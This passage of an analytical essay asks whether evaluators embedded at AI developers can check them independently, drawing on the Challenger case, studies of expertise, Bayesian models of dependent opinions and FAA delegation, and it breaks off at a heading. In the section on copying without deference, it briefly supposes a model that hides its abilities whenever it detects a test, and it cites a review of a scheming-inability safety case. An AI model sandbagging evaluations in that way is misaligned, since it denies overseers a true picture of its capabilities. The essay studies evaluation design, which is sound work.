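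The designers had predicted no damage to the boosters in flight. When some came back damaged, the engineers and managers who worked on them first treated this as an increased risk. They then looked for a cause, usually found one that seemed peculiar to that flight, and fixed it. They concluded from tests and calculations that the joint could tolerate damage of that size, so they reclassified the risk as acceptable. The boosters often came back undamaged from the next few flights, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, the group compared it with the damage it had already accepted instead of the original prediction of none.

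Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, and it didn't require anyone to be reckless. The shuttle was a new design meant for repeated use, so everyone expected it to need repairs between flights. The group could see that the seals were working but didn't understand why. They might have found out through testing, but that would have halted flights for a long time, and NASA had promised Congress a frequent and economical service. Following every procedure also reassured people that their conclusions were right.

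NASA tried to catch this sort of mistake by holding a Flight Readiness Review before each launch, in which people from outside the group attacked its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers received far more paper than they could read. They relied on briefings by the people who had done the engineering and, as Vaughan puts it, "could only challenge what was presented to them". Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour conceals things without anyone trying to hide them.

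NASA's internal safety staff were therefore also outsiders in one important respect, because they did not belong to the group interpreting the damage. An embedded evaluator could end up in the same position if she sits near the engineers but hears about a test only when somebody presents a finished slide.

The teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch shows how much information people in the same programme can fail to share. Thirty-four people took part from three sites, without video. The contractor's engineers in Utah recommended against launching, but they had prepared in a hurry and sent charts that they had not checked together. NASA managers found errors in the charts and criticised them harshly. The contractor's representatives left the line to talk privately, and their administrators returned to recommend launching. The engineers still objected, but people at the other sites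 didn't know this. Those people had been expecting a cancellation, which the engineers didn't realise. Some participants with useful information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently.

The engineers who knew the boosters best had the data to convince NASA, although several said after the Challenger disaster that they had lacked it. None of them had plotted temperature against damage for every launch, including the launches without damage. Two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, did so after the disaster. All four launches with joints colder than 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer launches.

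This is the best evidence in Vaughan's work for giving outsiders an insider's data. Its weakness is that the investigators already knew which part had failed and had been told that the cold might be to blame. An outsider arriving in 1985 would have had to choose which of 60 million parts to examine.

We also can't learn from disasters alone how often normalization leads to an accident. Engineers often discover that a machine behaves differently from its design and correctly decide that it doesn't matter, but no one has counted these cases. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a second case of normalization, but it comes from the same agency. Foam had been falling off the fuel tank and hitting shuttles for years, and after the accident the programme's manager held up a large piece and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan observes that someone in his job might have said the same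 about the O-rings before 1986.

An evaluator who had joined the booster group in 1980 would have read a competent analysis of each incident and might well have agreed with all of them. Freedom to publish would not have helped her, because she would have had nothing alarming to report. She would have needed some way to remember the original standard, such as a list made on her first day of what the designers said would never happen. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a record of the model behaviours that the company said, a year ago, it would find worrying.

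### The certainty trough

Before the Challenger accident, the few numerical estimates of the chance that a shuttle launch would fail differed by a factor of more than a thousand, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. One study used the boosters' track record to infer a booster failure rate of around one in a hundred, while NASA's Johnson Space Center used one in 100,000. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has a theory about which people are more confident in a technology.

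MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The United States published figures for how close its missiles would land to their targets, but it had never fired them along their wartime routes across the Arctic. Engineers inferred the missiles' accuracy on those routes from flights over test ranges. The figures therefore depended on many judgements about which tests counted and how similar the test flights were to wartime ones.

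MacKenzie's curve plots people's uncertainty against their distance from the making of the knowledge. Uncertainty is fairly high among those closest to that work, the engineers who design the instruments and analyse the tests. It falls to a low point, the certainty trough, among people who are committed to the programme and use the figures but did not produce them, such as military planners and senior managers. It is highest among people who distrust the whole institution or support a rival technology. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, belonged to this last group. He had long doubted the missiles, and made their unproven accuracy a campaign issue.

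The engineers are less certain because they remember how they got the number. They know about the test they discarded because a sensor had failed, and about the correction that seemed reasonable but could have been larger. The planner receives the figure without that history and has no reason to ask for it. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research. It wasn't plotted from survey answers, so it's better to treat it as a hypothesis than as a measurement.

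NASA partly fits the curve. Vaughan found that the people who worked on the boosters grew more doubtful and anxious. But each part needed an official verdict of "acceptable risk" before a launch, and the summaries sent up the hierarchy omitted most of the doubt. However, the same people kept recommending launches, so their private doubts did not make anyone safer.

On this theory, an evaluator's place on the curve depends more on what work she does than on where she sits. If she reads the developer's test reports and agrees with the company's general aims, she is in the trough, even if her desk is next to the people who wrote them. If she runs the tests herself and sees them crash, misgrade answers and give inconsistent results, she will come to share the doubts of people who produce such knowledge.

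The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed people who build general circulation models, the large computer simulations that project how greenhouse gases may change the climate, and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models, and she challenged the idea that the makers of knowledge are always its best judges. A modeller who has spent years with a simulated atmosphere and has a career invested in it may miss that its clouds look wrong, while a meteorologist who works with real observations may see this at once.

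Lahsen also found it hard to distinguish the makers of climate models from their users. Several groups in different places contribute to a climate model, so a person who writes the code for clouds may trust the ocean code without checking it. Similarly, someone who trains a model at a large AI company may know its weaknesses well but rely on another team's assurance that the monitoring software works.

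MacKenzie and Lahsen reached conflicting conclusions about whether building a technology leads people to doubt it, but they may have studied different kinds of users. MacKenzie's planners had only the figures the engineers gave them, while the users who impressed Lahsen knew something about the atmosphere that didn't come from the model. If that is the important difference, then distance from a technology does little good or harm by itself, and people judging its dangers gain most from evidence its makers did not supply.

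### What the sheep farmers knew

The farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, had that kind of evidence but struggled to get anyone to use it. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the fells, the high open land where their sheep grazed. On 13 May government scientists found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in local lamb, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry of agriculture banned moving or slaughtering sheep there and in parts of Wales for three weeks. Restrictions eventually affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the United Kingdom, a fifth of the national flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

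The scientists thought three weeks would be long enough because they expected the caesium to be out of the animals' reach soon. In lowland clay soils, caesium binds to the clay and plants take up little of it. Sheep would eat the contaminated grass once, clean grass would replace it, and the animals would gradually excrete what they had eaten. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots drew it up into new grass, the sheep ate it again, and the readings stayed high. The government extended the ban repeatedly and removed the last restrictions only in 2012.

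The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed farmers about the advice they had received. In his account, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the scientists' errors about farming matter as much as their error about soil. Officials suggested keeping lambs in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but farmers knew that valley grass was scarce and that they would need it later in the year. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts of a mineral that binds caesium. Farmers warned that penned hill sheep lose condition, which would spoil the comparison, and the scientists later abandoned the trial.

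The farmers also watched the scientists at work and saw readings vary between neighbouring fields, and sometimes between two measurements of the same animal. They then heard officials announce results without expressing doubt. In MacKenzie's terms, they had seen the knowledge being made, and it lowered their confidence in the experts. Their trust was already low because many of them lived near the Sellafield nuclear site and remembered the reactor fire there in 1957. Officials at first attributed the caesium to Chernobyl, but later conceded that much of it was older.

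The farmers could not measure caesium without the scientists' instruments, and Wynne doesn't claim that they predicted its behaviour in peat. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, found it hardly surprising that local people distrusted experts and struggled with the science, though it accepted that the official advice rested on a false model of upland soil. The farmers could have listed the ways in which their hills differed from the places the scientists had in mind. An outside evaluator applying a standard test to a particular company needs the same kind of help, and the person who can give it may be a junior engineer whom nobody thinks of as an expert on risk.

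### Can someone judge a practice without practising it?

Unlike many of Wynne's admirers, Collins and Evans argued in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the farmers deserved a hearing because they were experts on sheep and fells, though without formal credentials, and not because they were members of the public. They wanted to separate who has relevant expertise from who has a political right to take part in a decision. Their theory supports more public involvement in some technical decisions and less in others.

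Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work, such as farming sheep or building a detector. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the work as fluently as the people who do it, without being able to do it. A good specialist journalist or the manager of a large laboratory might have some. They argue that in Cumbria, a scientist with enough interactional expertise in hill farming could have carried the farmers' knowledge into the official discussion.

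Reading is probably not enough to acquire expertise. In the early 1970s Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that nobody had succeeded using written instructions alone. They needed contact with someone who had built one. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), he describes expertise as acquired through socialisation within expert communities. If so, a developer that sends an evaluator every relevant document has still not passed on part of what its staff know, perhaps without realising it.

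Collins and his colleagues test for interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge who has a certain skill or experience puts open-ended questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who pretends to. If the judge can't tell which is which, the pretender passes. *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (Mind Hacks, 2008) recounts an experiment in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal vision by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about red and green. People without perfect pitch, who have seldom lived among those who have it, did much worse when they pretended to have it.

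Collins also took the test. He and a physicist who worked on gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, answered the same technical questions in writing. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not decide who was the physicist, and two chose Collins. According to Collins's page at Cardiff University, *Nature* reported this in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges".

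The result shows that a person can learn to talk like an expert without doing the work, but only after long immersion in these cases. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, dates his first contact with the field to 1972, when he conducted eight interviews, and he did 14 more on a later round of visits. He passed the test over thirty years after he began, though he had not been with the physicists for all of that time. The colour-blind players had a lifetime of immersion. Neither case establishes how little immersion would be enough, and an evaluator who has spent years testing models starts far ahead of a sociologist entering a physics laboratory. She would mainly need to learn how the company's systems fit together and which of its rules people actually follow. That might take months rather than decades, but the imitation games cannot show how long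 it would take.

Using the game to qualify judges raises another problem, because a player passes by giving the answers an insider would give. An outsider who had mastered the language of the booster engineers in 1985 would have described ring damage as an acceptable risk and would have fooled any judge from Marshall. The test measures fluency, which includes repeating the assumptions that a checker is supposed to question.

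Collins was aware of this risk in his own work. When physicists announced in February 2016 that they had detected gravitational waves, he too believed the detection was real. But in his essay on the event, *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016), he says the sociologist's job also requires them to "step back" and look at the same world "from the estranged perspective". An embedded evaluator has to do something similar, probably several times a week and under deadlines.

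### When nobody knows the right answer

The experimenter's regress comes from Collins's earlier work on the same physicists. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were detecting gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, which could mean that there were no waves strong enough to detect or that the new detectors were not good enough.

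A working laser could vaporise concrete, and everyone accepted that as proof that it worked, whatever they thought of the person who built it. Collins found that gravitational-wave physicists had no such test. They disagreed about which of the rival experiments to take seriously, and their reasons included the laboratory's reputation and the experimenter's personality.

By 1975 most physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Some of the evidence against him was easy for anyone to understand. He had reported that one of his detectors and another laboratory's had picked up signals at the same moments, but he had misread the other laboratory's clock, and the two recordings were about four hours apart. His critics also sent pulses of known energy into their bars to show that they could detect them. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape from the artificial pulses. The critics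 also applied his preferred method of analysis to their own data and still found nothing. Allan Franklin draws on this record to argue that physicists can reason their way out of the regress. Collins replied that his claim was that the experimental results did not force the conclusion by themselves, so the physicists also had to decide whom to trust. He said he had never called Weber's critics irrational or claimed that replication was impossible.

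Tests of AI models can resemble either case. If a model breaks into a protected computer, the result is as clear as the vaporised concrete, and nobody needs to argue about whether the test was sensitive enough. If the model fails, the evaluator, like the physicists whose bars detected nothing, can't tell from that result alone whether the model lacks the ability or the test missed it.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the model has a dangerous ability, and let *s* be the probability that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. Assume that the test never gives a false alarm. After a null result, the probability that the model has the ability is

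*q*(1 − *s*) / (*q*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *q*).

Suppose that *q* is 50%. If the test would reveal the ability nine times out of ten when it is present, a null result lowers the probability to about 9%. If the test would reveal it only half the time, the probability is still 33%. A developer that trusts its test and a critic who doesn't can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same null result. The regress is about the value of *s*, which the formula doesn't provide, and for a new ability there may be no earlier model to try the test on.

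An evaluator inside the company can at least see which prompts the testers gave up on and whether the tools were working. She may also be able to run the kind of blind test that gravitational-wave physicists ran in 2010, when a few of them secretly added a fake signal to the data from their new detectors. Hundreds of their colleagues analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. This tested the people as well as the machines, since a group used to explaining away odd readings might have explained away that one too. A developer could let an outsider plant faults in a model or a monitoring system, provided that the people being tested did not know which faults were real.

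### Where a judge should stand

The studies give some support to placing evaluators inside companies, but they suggest that where evaluators work matters less than what they do. Evaluators are well placed when they can see the raw evidence before anyone has summarised it and compare it with something the company did not provide. The commission's investigators had all the launch records, the meteorologists had their own observations, and the farmers knew their hills. An evaluator who only attends meetings and reads reports has neither advantage, whatever her contract says about access. She should spend a good part of her time running tests and reading logs that she has chosen herself.

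The studies disagree about how long an embedded evaluator should stay. Collins's work implies that newcomers misunderstand a good deal until they have spent a long time with practitioners. Vaughan's implies that the same contact teaches people what to stop worrying about. Both are probably right, which would mean that an evaluator gets better at interpreting what she sees but is less often surprised by it. Rotating evaluators brings in people who can still be surprised, but who understand less of what they see. One easy compromise would be for every new evaluator to write down what seems strange in the first few weeks, and for someone else to check later whether the evaluator found an explanation for each item or just got used to it.

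They also disagree about whom she should listen to. MacKenzie would have her listen to the people who make the measurements, and Lahsen to well-informed users who have their own evidence. Wynne would add the people who live with the consequences. Collins and Evans would first ask what each of these people has the experience to know. For example, a nurse may know more than the developer's engineers about how hospital staff would use a model under pressure.

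None of these researchers observed a checker who had full access to the evidence and was also independent of the organisation being examined. At NASA, one body had the access and another had the independence. NASA's failure is some reason to try combining the two, but it can't show that the combination would have worked. Aviation and banking have tried to combine them by having regulators or their delegates work inside firms, so their records are a more direct test.

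## How much does a second opinion add when it rests on the developer's own data?

Checkers inside an organisation seem to do best when they can compare its account with evidence it did not supply. But most of what an embedded evaluator sees comes from the developer, so it is unclear how much her agreement with the developer adds. In November 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the pace of the company's research matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that Anthropic had given METR internal data and interviews with its researchers. Even if METR was entirely free to disagree, outsiders may learn less from the match than they would if METR had worked from other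 evidence.

### When one report predicts another

Two good reports on the same model will usually agree because both depend on what the model is like, so agreement alone is no sign of copying. We need to know whether one report still predicts the other once the true risk is known. If the evaluator misses dangerous models at the same rate whether or not the developer missed them too, the developer's misses don't predict hers. If the same is true of false alarms about safe models, the two reports are conditionally independent given the true risk.

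A likelihood ratio measures how far a report should change our minds. It compares how often we would get that report if the model were dangerous with how often we would get it if the model were safe:

odds of danger after the report = odds before × P(report | dangerous) / P(report | safe)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. If two reports are conditionally independent, we can multiply their separate ratios. Otherwise we have to calculate the evaluator's ratio from how likely she is to say "safe" *given that the developer has already said it*, and that can bring her ratio much closer to 1.

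Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this reasoning to ask how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Counting the experts on each side can mislead if some of them only repeat what others believe. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his word. The same is true of a rumour we hear from four people who all got it from the same place.

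Someone who agrees with an expert only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls her a "non-discriminating reflector". A second person's agreement has value only if she had some chance of catching the expert's mistakes. She could have reached her view independently, as a second eyewitness does, or she could have started from the expert's reasons, looked for objections he had not considered, and agreed only after answering them.

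Embedded evaluators will often have to take the second route. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers examined a developer's written argument that a model was unable to scheme, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They found that the evaluations only weakly supported the argument, because the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks while the claim was about the absence of dangerous internal capabilities. Evaluators can find a gap like that in the developer's own documents.

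Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Some followers' agreement is informative. If an evaluator spent a year checking a developer's testing team before she began to trust its verdicts, her trust is evidence that the team is good. But readers would need to know about that year to count her trust as evidence.

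### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a new model is dangerous. The developer calls a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 40% of the time. A "safe" verdict from the developer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 9.5%.

An embedded evaluator now gives a second opinion. When she judges alone, she misses danger only 10% of the time and calls a safe model safe 95% of the time. But 70% of the time she repeats the developer's verdict. If the developer has said "safe", the probability that she says it too is

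- 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.73 if the model is dangerous
- 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985 if the model is safe

Her ratio is about 0.74, and her "safe" lowers the chance of danger from 9.5% to about 7.2%.

A hypothetical outsider knows much less than she does and calls a dangerous model safe half the time, but he always judges alone. He also calls a safe model safe 95% of the time. His ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and his verdict of "safe" lowers the chance of danger to about 5.2%. An evaluator who had the embedded evaluator's knowledge but never copied would lower it to about 1.1%.

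| Who gives the second opinion | Chance of danger if they also say "safe" | Chance of danger if they say "dangerous" | Share of dangerous models that both call safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator who copies 70% of the time | 7.2% | 65% | 29% |
| Outsider who judges alone | 5.2% | 51% | 20% |
| Well-informed evaluator who never copies | 1.1% | 65% | 4% |

If *c* is the share of the time that the embedded evaluator copies, her "safe" is worth the same as the outsider's when

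(*c* + 0.10(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.95(1 − *c*)) = 0.50 / 0.95

which gives a *c* of about 46%. If she copies more than that, readers learn more from the outsider's "safe" than from hers, despite everything she has seen.

More access would not fix this. Even if the copying evaluator had enough information never to miss a danger when she judged alone, the chance of danger after she said "safe" would still be 7.0%, because most of the time she wouldn't be using what she knew. A developer that wants its evaluators' approval to count as evidence should therefore care at least as much about whether they judge for themselves as about how many systems they can access.

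Copying looks purely harmful in the example because of the kind of copying it describes. Repeating the developer's verdict raises the evaluator's chance of saying "safe" from 10% to 73% when the model is dangerous and the developer has missed it, but only from 95% to 98.5% when the model is safe. Other kinds of dependence work differently. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes this point against a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more autonomously. The proof assumed that the more and less autonomous groups were equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Since the less autonomous group agreed more often overall, it had to agree more often on false ones. If we instead assume that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the less autonomous group's agreement is more reliable.

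Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some rival explanations but need each other's help to rule out the rest. When they talk, their verdicts become both more dependent on each other and more accurate. An evaluator who asks an engineer what an odd log entry means may benefit in the same way, as long as she thinks about the answer before accepting it. Keeping her away from the staff would reduce the dependence, but it would also leave any misreading of the entry uncorrected.

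### Copying without deference

Two reports can share mistakes even if neither side defers to the other. The evaluator and the developer may have read the same logs, and a fault in the logging would mislead both. METR's staff at Anthropic could also miss problems that the company's internal tools don't show. Or both sides may start from the same threat model, an account of who or what might cause harm and by what steps. If it leaves out a route to disaster, two honest teams could test every route it includes and both miss the one it omits.

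The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same when we derive or measure it in several independent ways. Three independent methods that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in a thousand. By contrast, an argument that needs ten steps, each 95% reliable, holds up only about 60% of the time. Wimsatt warns of illusory robustness, which occurs when we wrongly assume that methods are independent. Several analyses of one developer's data carry this risk because they all start from the same data, even if they look like separate methods.

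In the 1970s, biologists had a number of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a group, even if it harms the individuals who have it. Almost all of the models implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it in flour beetles and found that it could be a powerful force. When he went back to the twelve models, he found five recurring simplifying assumptions, all of them unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. The modellers had learned to simplify in the same way. Bias in favour of a conclusion can't explain their agreement, because some of them were sympathetic to group selection.

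Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, offer a formula for this, borrowed from reliability engineering. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that audit other AI systems, but the arithmetic also works for people who share a log. Let γ be the probability that something shared makes every reviewer miss a fault, and *q* the probability that a reviewer misses it for her own reasons otherwise. Then *k* reviewers all miss it with probability

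γ + (1 − γ)*q*^*k*

Suppose the shared logs hide a fault 10% of the time, and each reviewer independently misses it 20% of the time when the logs do show it. One reviewer then misses the fault 28% of the time, two both miss it 13.6% of the time, and three all miss it 10.7% of the time. Adding more reviewers who rely on the same logs can't bring the rate below 10%, though one person with a different source of evidence might.

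Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test of nine language models from seven model families, which found that their combined judgments were worth roughly two independent votes. If an evaluator grades her tests with the same language model as the developer, her scores will partly repeat the developer's.

Verifying that the developer hasn't altered its records doesn't show that the records are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander separate who could have changed a record from what the record covers. They describe a system that took digital fingerprints of web pages so that anyone could detect tampering. Its operators had to exclude 82 addresses because the system might have read only part of the page, and for 74 of those it had stopped at exactly its size limit. The fingerprints would have been genuine, but of incomplete pages. Similarly, an evaluator could prove that no one had altered a log and still not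 know that half of the company's agents never wrote to it.

Complete separation wouldn't guarantee conditional independence either. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that lines of evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Similarly, a model that hides its abilities whenever it detects a test would be hard for every evaluator to assess.

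The worked example therefore relies on an assumption that favors the outsider. He misses half of all dangerous models, and the calculation assumes that he also misses half of those the developer missed. But those may be harder to detect. If he misses 70% of them, a model that both he and the developer call safe still has about a 7.2% chance of being dangerous, no lower than with the copying evaluator.

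### Variety does not always confirm more

It would be natural to conclude that two different sources always support a claim better than one source used twice. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proved that this is false. They imagine an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or completely useless, and we don't know which. A useless instrument ignores the facts and gives a positive report with probability *a*. Let *r* be the probability that the instrument is reliable. If we get two positive reports on the same point, they support the hypothesis more when they come from two separate instruments only if

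(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1/2

In one of their cases, the hypothesis starts at 50%, and both *a* and *r* are 0.2. The instruments test for something that is present 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Two positive reports from a single instrument raise the hypothesis to 80%, while one from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%. With these settings, a useless instrument seldom gives one positive report and even more rarely gives two, so the repetition suggests that the instrument works.

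This result generally doesn't justify a developer repeating its own tests for dangerous abilities when they report "safe". Weak elicitation makes almost any model look safe, so a useless test is likely to report "safe". When that probability, *a*, is above one half, separate instruments provide stronger evidence than a repeated test, whatever the value of *r*. The exception, where repeating the same test is better, is more relevant to findings of danger. A broken hacking test rarely ends with the model inside a protected computer, so if the same test produces that outcome twice, we have good reason to believe it.

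Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can make us *less* confident in a hypothesis. This can happen when the same instrument tests two different consequences of the hypothesis, we already had little trust in the instrument, and it tends to give positive reports regardless. The second report then mostly suggests that the instrument would give a positive result for anything. Similarly, a reader who sees the same reviewer clear a model on hacking and then on biology, using weak tests both times, could reasonably become less confident that the model is safe.

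How much of this applies here depends on how we think unreliable sources behave. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that variety helps again if unreliable sources are consistently biased in one direction instead of random. Consistent bias seems closer to how a weak capability evaluation fails. But variety could again fail to help when he allowed sources to be partly independent, as embedded evaluators are. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both approaches treat an unreliable instrument's reports as irrelevant to the truth, whereas a mediocre test of an AI model usually provides some information.

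Schupbach thinks the usual probabilistic definitions of diverse evidence are unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. An evaluator can apply a rough version of this idea without mathematics by listing what else might explain the developer's "safe" verdict, such as poor prompts or a gap in the logs, and asking which of these her own work would have exposed. If it would have exposed none of them, her agreement adds very little.

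### What a disagreement is worth

Copying weakens the evidence from agreement much more than the evidence from dissent. In the worked example, the embedded evaluator can contradict the developer only when she isn't copying. If the developer has said "safe", she says "dangerous" with probability 0.3 × 0.90 when the model is dangerous and 0.3 × 0.05 when it is safe. The 0.3 cancels, so the likelihood ratio is 18, the same as if she never copied, and the chance of danger rises from 9.5% to about 65%.

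Copying does make an embedded evaluator less likely to dissent. When the developer has missed a danger, she speaks up 27% of the time instead of 90%. A reader who suspects she is too close to the company should therefore discount her reassurances but still take her warnings seriously. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes METR's criticism that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's research was speeding up. METR's reliance on Anthropic's data was little reason to dismiss that criticism.

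This assumes that she rarely raises false alarms. If she called 30% of safe models dangerous when judging alone, perhaps because frightening findings attract donors, the ratio would fall from 18 to 3, and her dissent would raise the chance to only 24%.

### Looking for signs of copying

Nobody can observe the copying rate, and the evaluator may not know her own, since adopting a colleague's assumption feels much like noticing that it is true. How often she disagrees with the developer gives some indication. On the invented numbers, an evaluator who copies 70% of the time would contradict about 4% of the developer's "safe" verdicts, and one who never copies would contradict about 13%. Over twenty such verdicts on different models, the first has a 45% chance of never disagreeing, and the second has a 6% chance. Twenty agreements in a row would therefore be fairly strong evidence of copying,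 but few evaluators will soon have twenty comparable reviews of one company.

A record with few disagreements could also mean that the developer is usually right, or that it corrects its report whenever the evaluator objects to a draft. The second possibility is easy to check if both sides keep the drafts and a log of changes.

Comparing evaluators with one another may be more informative. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of studies with drug company sponsors. The gap doesn't show that any particular study was biased, and companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. But a similar gap between embedded evaluators and outsiders testing the same models would need explaining.

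An evaluator could also write down her verdict before she sees the developer's, and later publish both her first and final verdicts. If she nearly always moved towards the developer, readers could ask what had persuaded her. This would reveal deference but not the influence of shared logs or threat models, which would already have shaped her first verdict. Planting the same faults for the developer's team and the evaluator to find could reveal some of that influence. If the evaluator misses mostly the faults that the team missed, their errors aren't conditionally independent. The faults would have to be of a kind that neither side had thought of, but whoever plants them may have learned the subject from the same people and have the same blind spots.

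Goldman thinks an expert's past track record may be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't judge a prediction of an eclipse years in advance, but anyone outside on the day can see whether it was right. People can sometimes confirm a warning about an AI model in the same way, by seeing the model do what an evaluator said it could do. A "safe" verdict is harder to confirm, because a dangerous model may go years without anyone using it to cause harm.

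## What happened when other industries let firms host, choose or pay their checkers?

Evaluators have spent too little time inside AI companies for anyone to count how often they defer to their hosts. Aircraft makers, banks, nuclear plants, factories and drug companies have hosted, chosen or paid their checkers for decades, and some of those arrangements went badly enough to prompt investigations. A checker may miss a problem, see it but wrongly judge it acceptable, or judge it correctly but find that nobody acts on what she says. More access helps only in the first case.

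### Why aviation regulators rely on the manufacturer's engineers

Before a US airline can carry passengers on a new aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA does little of this work itself. It authorises engineers who are employed and paid by the manufacturer to oversee tests, check calculations and approve designs on its behalf, a practice that Congress first allowed in the 1920s. These engineers usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and hold key technical jobs on the aircraft they assess.

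Delegation saves the government money, but the sociologist John Downer argues in *Trust and technology* (2010) that regulators of advanced technology would have to delegate anyway, because they lack the tacit knowledge to judge it. *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of a test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The birds are meant to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, which depends on the design of the fan blades and the speed and mass of the bird. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots and maintained that a faster bird would stress the blades less. The pilots' association doubted this and pointed out that aircraft were flying faster than that at low altitude. Such decisions still depend on judgement, even with help from materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, and testing an aircraft involves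 many of them.

The people who build aircraft are better at certification judgements than their regulators. A 1989 review found that the FAA had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff didn't know the system well enough to say how to test it. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of engineers doing delegated work in the FAA's two main branches grew by 330%, while the number of FAA certification staff grew by 31%. In 1993 Congress's investigative office estimated that the FAA delegated 90 to 95% of its regulatory activities.

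According to Downer, the FAA copes by judging the people instead of the machine, which he calls second-order regulation. An FAA official who can't tell whether a flight-control computer is safe can still find out whether other engineers respect the person vouching for it, and whether that person would put his career ahead of reporting an awkward result. Much of this information is gossip, and Downer thinks regulators are right to use it. In 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the FAA concentrate on the quality of manufacturers' design teams instead of looking for problems in particular designs.

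Embedded evaluators could do something similar. Six people can't repeat all of a large developer's tests, but within a few months they could learn which teams are careful and whose reassurances to discount. Relying on reputation is risky, though, because an engineer's reputation comes from colleagues who share his assumptions. If they all overlook the same problem, the most respected engineer probably does too.

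Downer describes a blind spot that affects the whole aviation industry. Engineers define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, which makes it hard for the FAA to argue for equipment that helps people survive a crash, such as smoke hoods and backward-facing seats. Yet about 80% of US airline accidents are survivable, meaning the impact alone need not kill the passengers. By some estimates, fire, smoke or fumes cause three-quarters of the deaths in those accidents.

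Defenders of delegation reply that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as regulators do. After a series of accidents involving the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy it and few bought its successor. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because a manufacturer may also stake its survival on a new design and then find delays very expensive. The accident record favours the defenders. Investigators identified a cause for 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991, and attributed only 12.5% of these to the aircraft's design or systems, against 71.7% to human error. Extensive delegation was therefore compatible with well-designed aircraft for a long time.

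### What Boeing's delegated engineers knew

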